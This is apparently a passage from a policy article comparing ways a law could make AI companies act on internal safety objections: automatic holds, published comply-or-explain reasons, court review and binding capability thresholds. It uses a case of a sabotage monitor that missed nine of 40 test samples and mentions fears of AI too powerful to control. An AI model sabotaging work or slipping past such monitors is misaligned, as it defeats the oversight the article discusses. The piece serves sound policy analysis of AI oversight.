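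The danger is that anyone could delay a launch by objecting. If a developer's staff filed 30 objections a year and each caused its own two-week hold, the holds would add up to more than a year. The law would need a quick check to screen out objections with no technical basis, and a limit of one hold per decision unless new evidence appeared. The hold should also cover only the disputed use. For example, if the objection were about letting a new model work on security code, the company could keep the model away from that code and continue to use it for everything else.

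Such a hold would cause Anthropic little extra delay, because the company already bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from doing research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. That is the same as the ten working days in the monitor case, so a review could take place while the model was waiting. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would leave time for a fuller examination and an appeal. After any of these periods, though, a company under competitive pressure could still reject the reviewers' advice.

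Under **comply or explain with publication**, the people who know the model best make the decision, and one of them must sign the reasons. Of the four options, it therefore best preserves the company's responsibility. It also gives politicians little to bargain with, since they can't grant or withhold permission.

Publishing a non-binding opinion puts little pressure on a company that has much to lose from delay, because it may prefer a bad headline to losing six weeks. If a model is only used internally, there may be no customer who cares enough to complain. Employees might also write more cautiously if they expected to be quoted in a published opinion, although the reviewers could publish their reasoning without quoting anyone.

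**A court decision** gives the final word to a judge, whom the Commerce Secretary can't dismiss. This answers the worry about political use better than any procedure inside a department, provided the judge looks closely at the evidence. In the Pentagon dispute, two courts reached different conclusions about related measures, so independence does not guarantee a predictable result.

Judges also know less about AI than either side. Federal courts can appoint their own expert witnesses, which would help if the review body kept a list of cleared specialists with no ties to the company. Speed is harder to fix, because a judge who needed two weeks could not decide the monitor case before the model started work unless the law combined the hearing with an automatic hold. And if only the Commerce Secretary can bring a case, a judge will never hear a researcher's warning that the Secretary ignores.

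**Binding power above a set risk level** would limit compulsion to the most serious cases and keep the review advisory in the rest. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both work this way, and both set the level at an "imminent" catastrophic risk. The researcher's objection in the monitor case would probably not meet that test, even if the reviewers supported it.

Fathom, a non-profit organisation that promotes independent checks on AI companies, has called for powers to intervene before danger is imminent. Amodei's November essay proposes similar powers. According to Hot Air's summary, a qualified agency such as CAISSI would set capability thresholds for models and list the safety and security measures required above each one. It could block the training or use of any model that was too capable for its safeguards, without having to show that a disaster was close.

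This would make the monitor case much easier to decide. Suppose the rule required any model that can write and run code unaided to have a monitor that catches at least 95 per cent of sabotage in a standard test. A monitor that missed nine samples out of 40 would fail. The reviewers would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and the company would have known the standard in advance. Every competitor would face the same rule, which answers the worry about competition.

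But someone has to choose the 95 per cent, and the largest companies would have the most influence over the choice. The standard could also be wrong, as Amodei's warning about rigid lists suggests. A company might spend months improving its test score while the real danger lay elsewhere. Powers to act earlier also rest on weaker evidence, so they would lead to more mistaken stops and give a hostile official more pretexts to intervene. A sensible limit would match the measure to the evidence. An agency could restrict a model's access to sensitive systems as soon as a safeguard failed its test, but would need proof of a graver danger to shut the model down.

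Some critics think none of this goes far enough. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban any AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Someone who expects such a system to be uncontrollable whatever its safeguards would want a ban rather than a threshold that a company can meet.

In the United States, the duty to examine an objection may be easier to pass into law than any binding power. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and the Democrats will have 56 senators in January. Wiblin thinks that is too few to pass strong binding rules at today's level of concern, but sees signs that whistleblower protections for AI staff and compulsory incident reporting could win veto-proof majorities.
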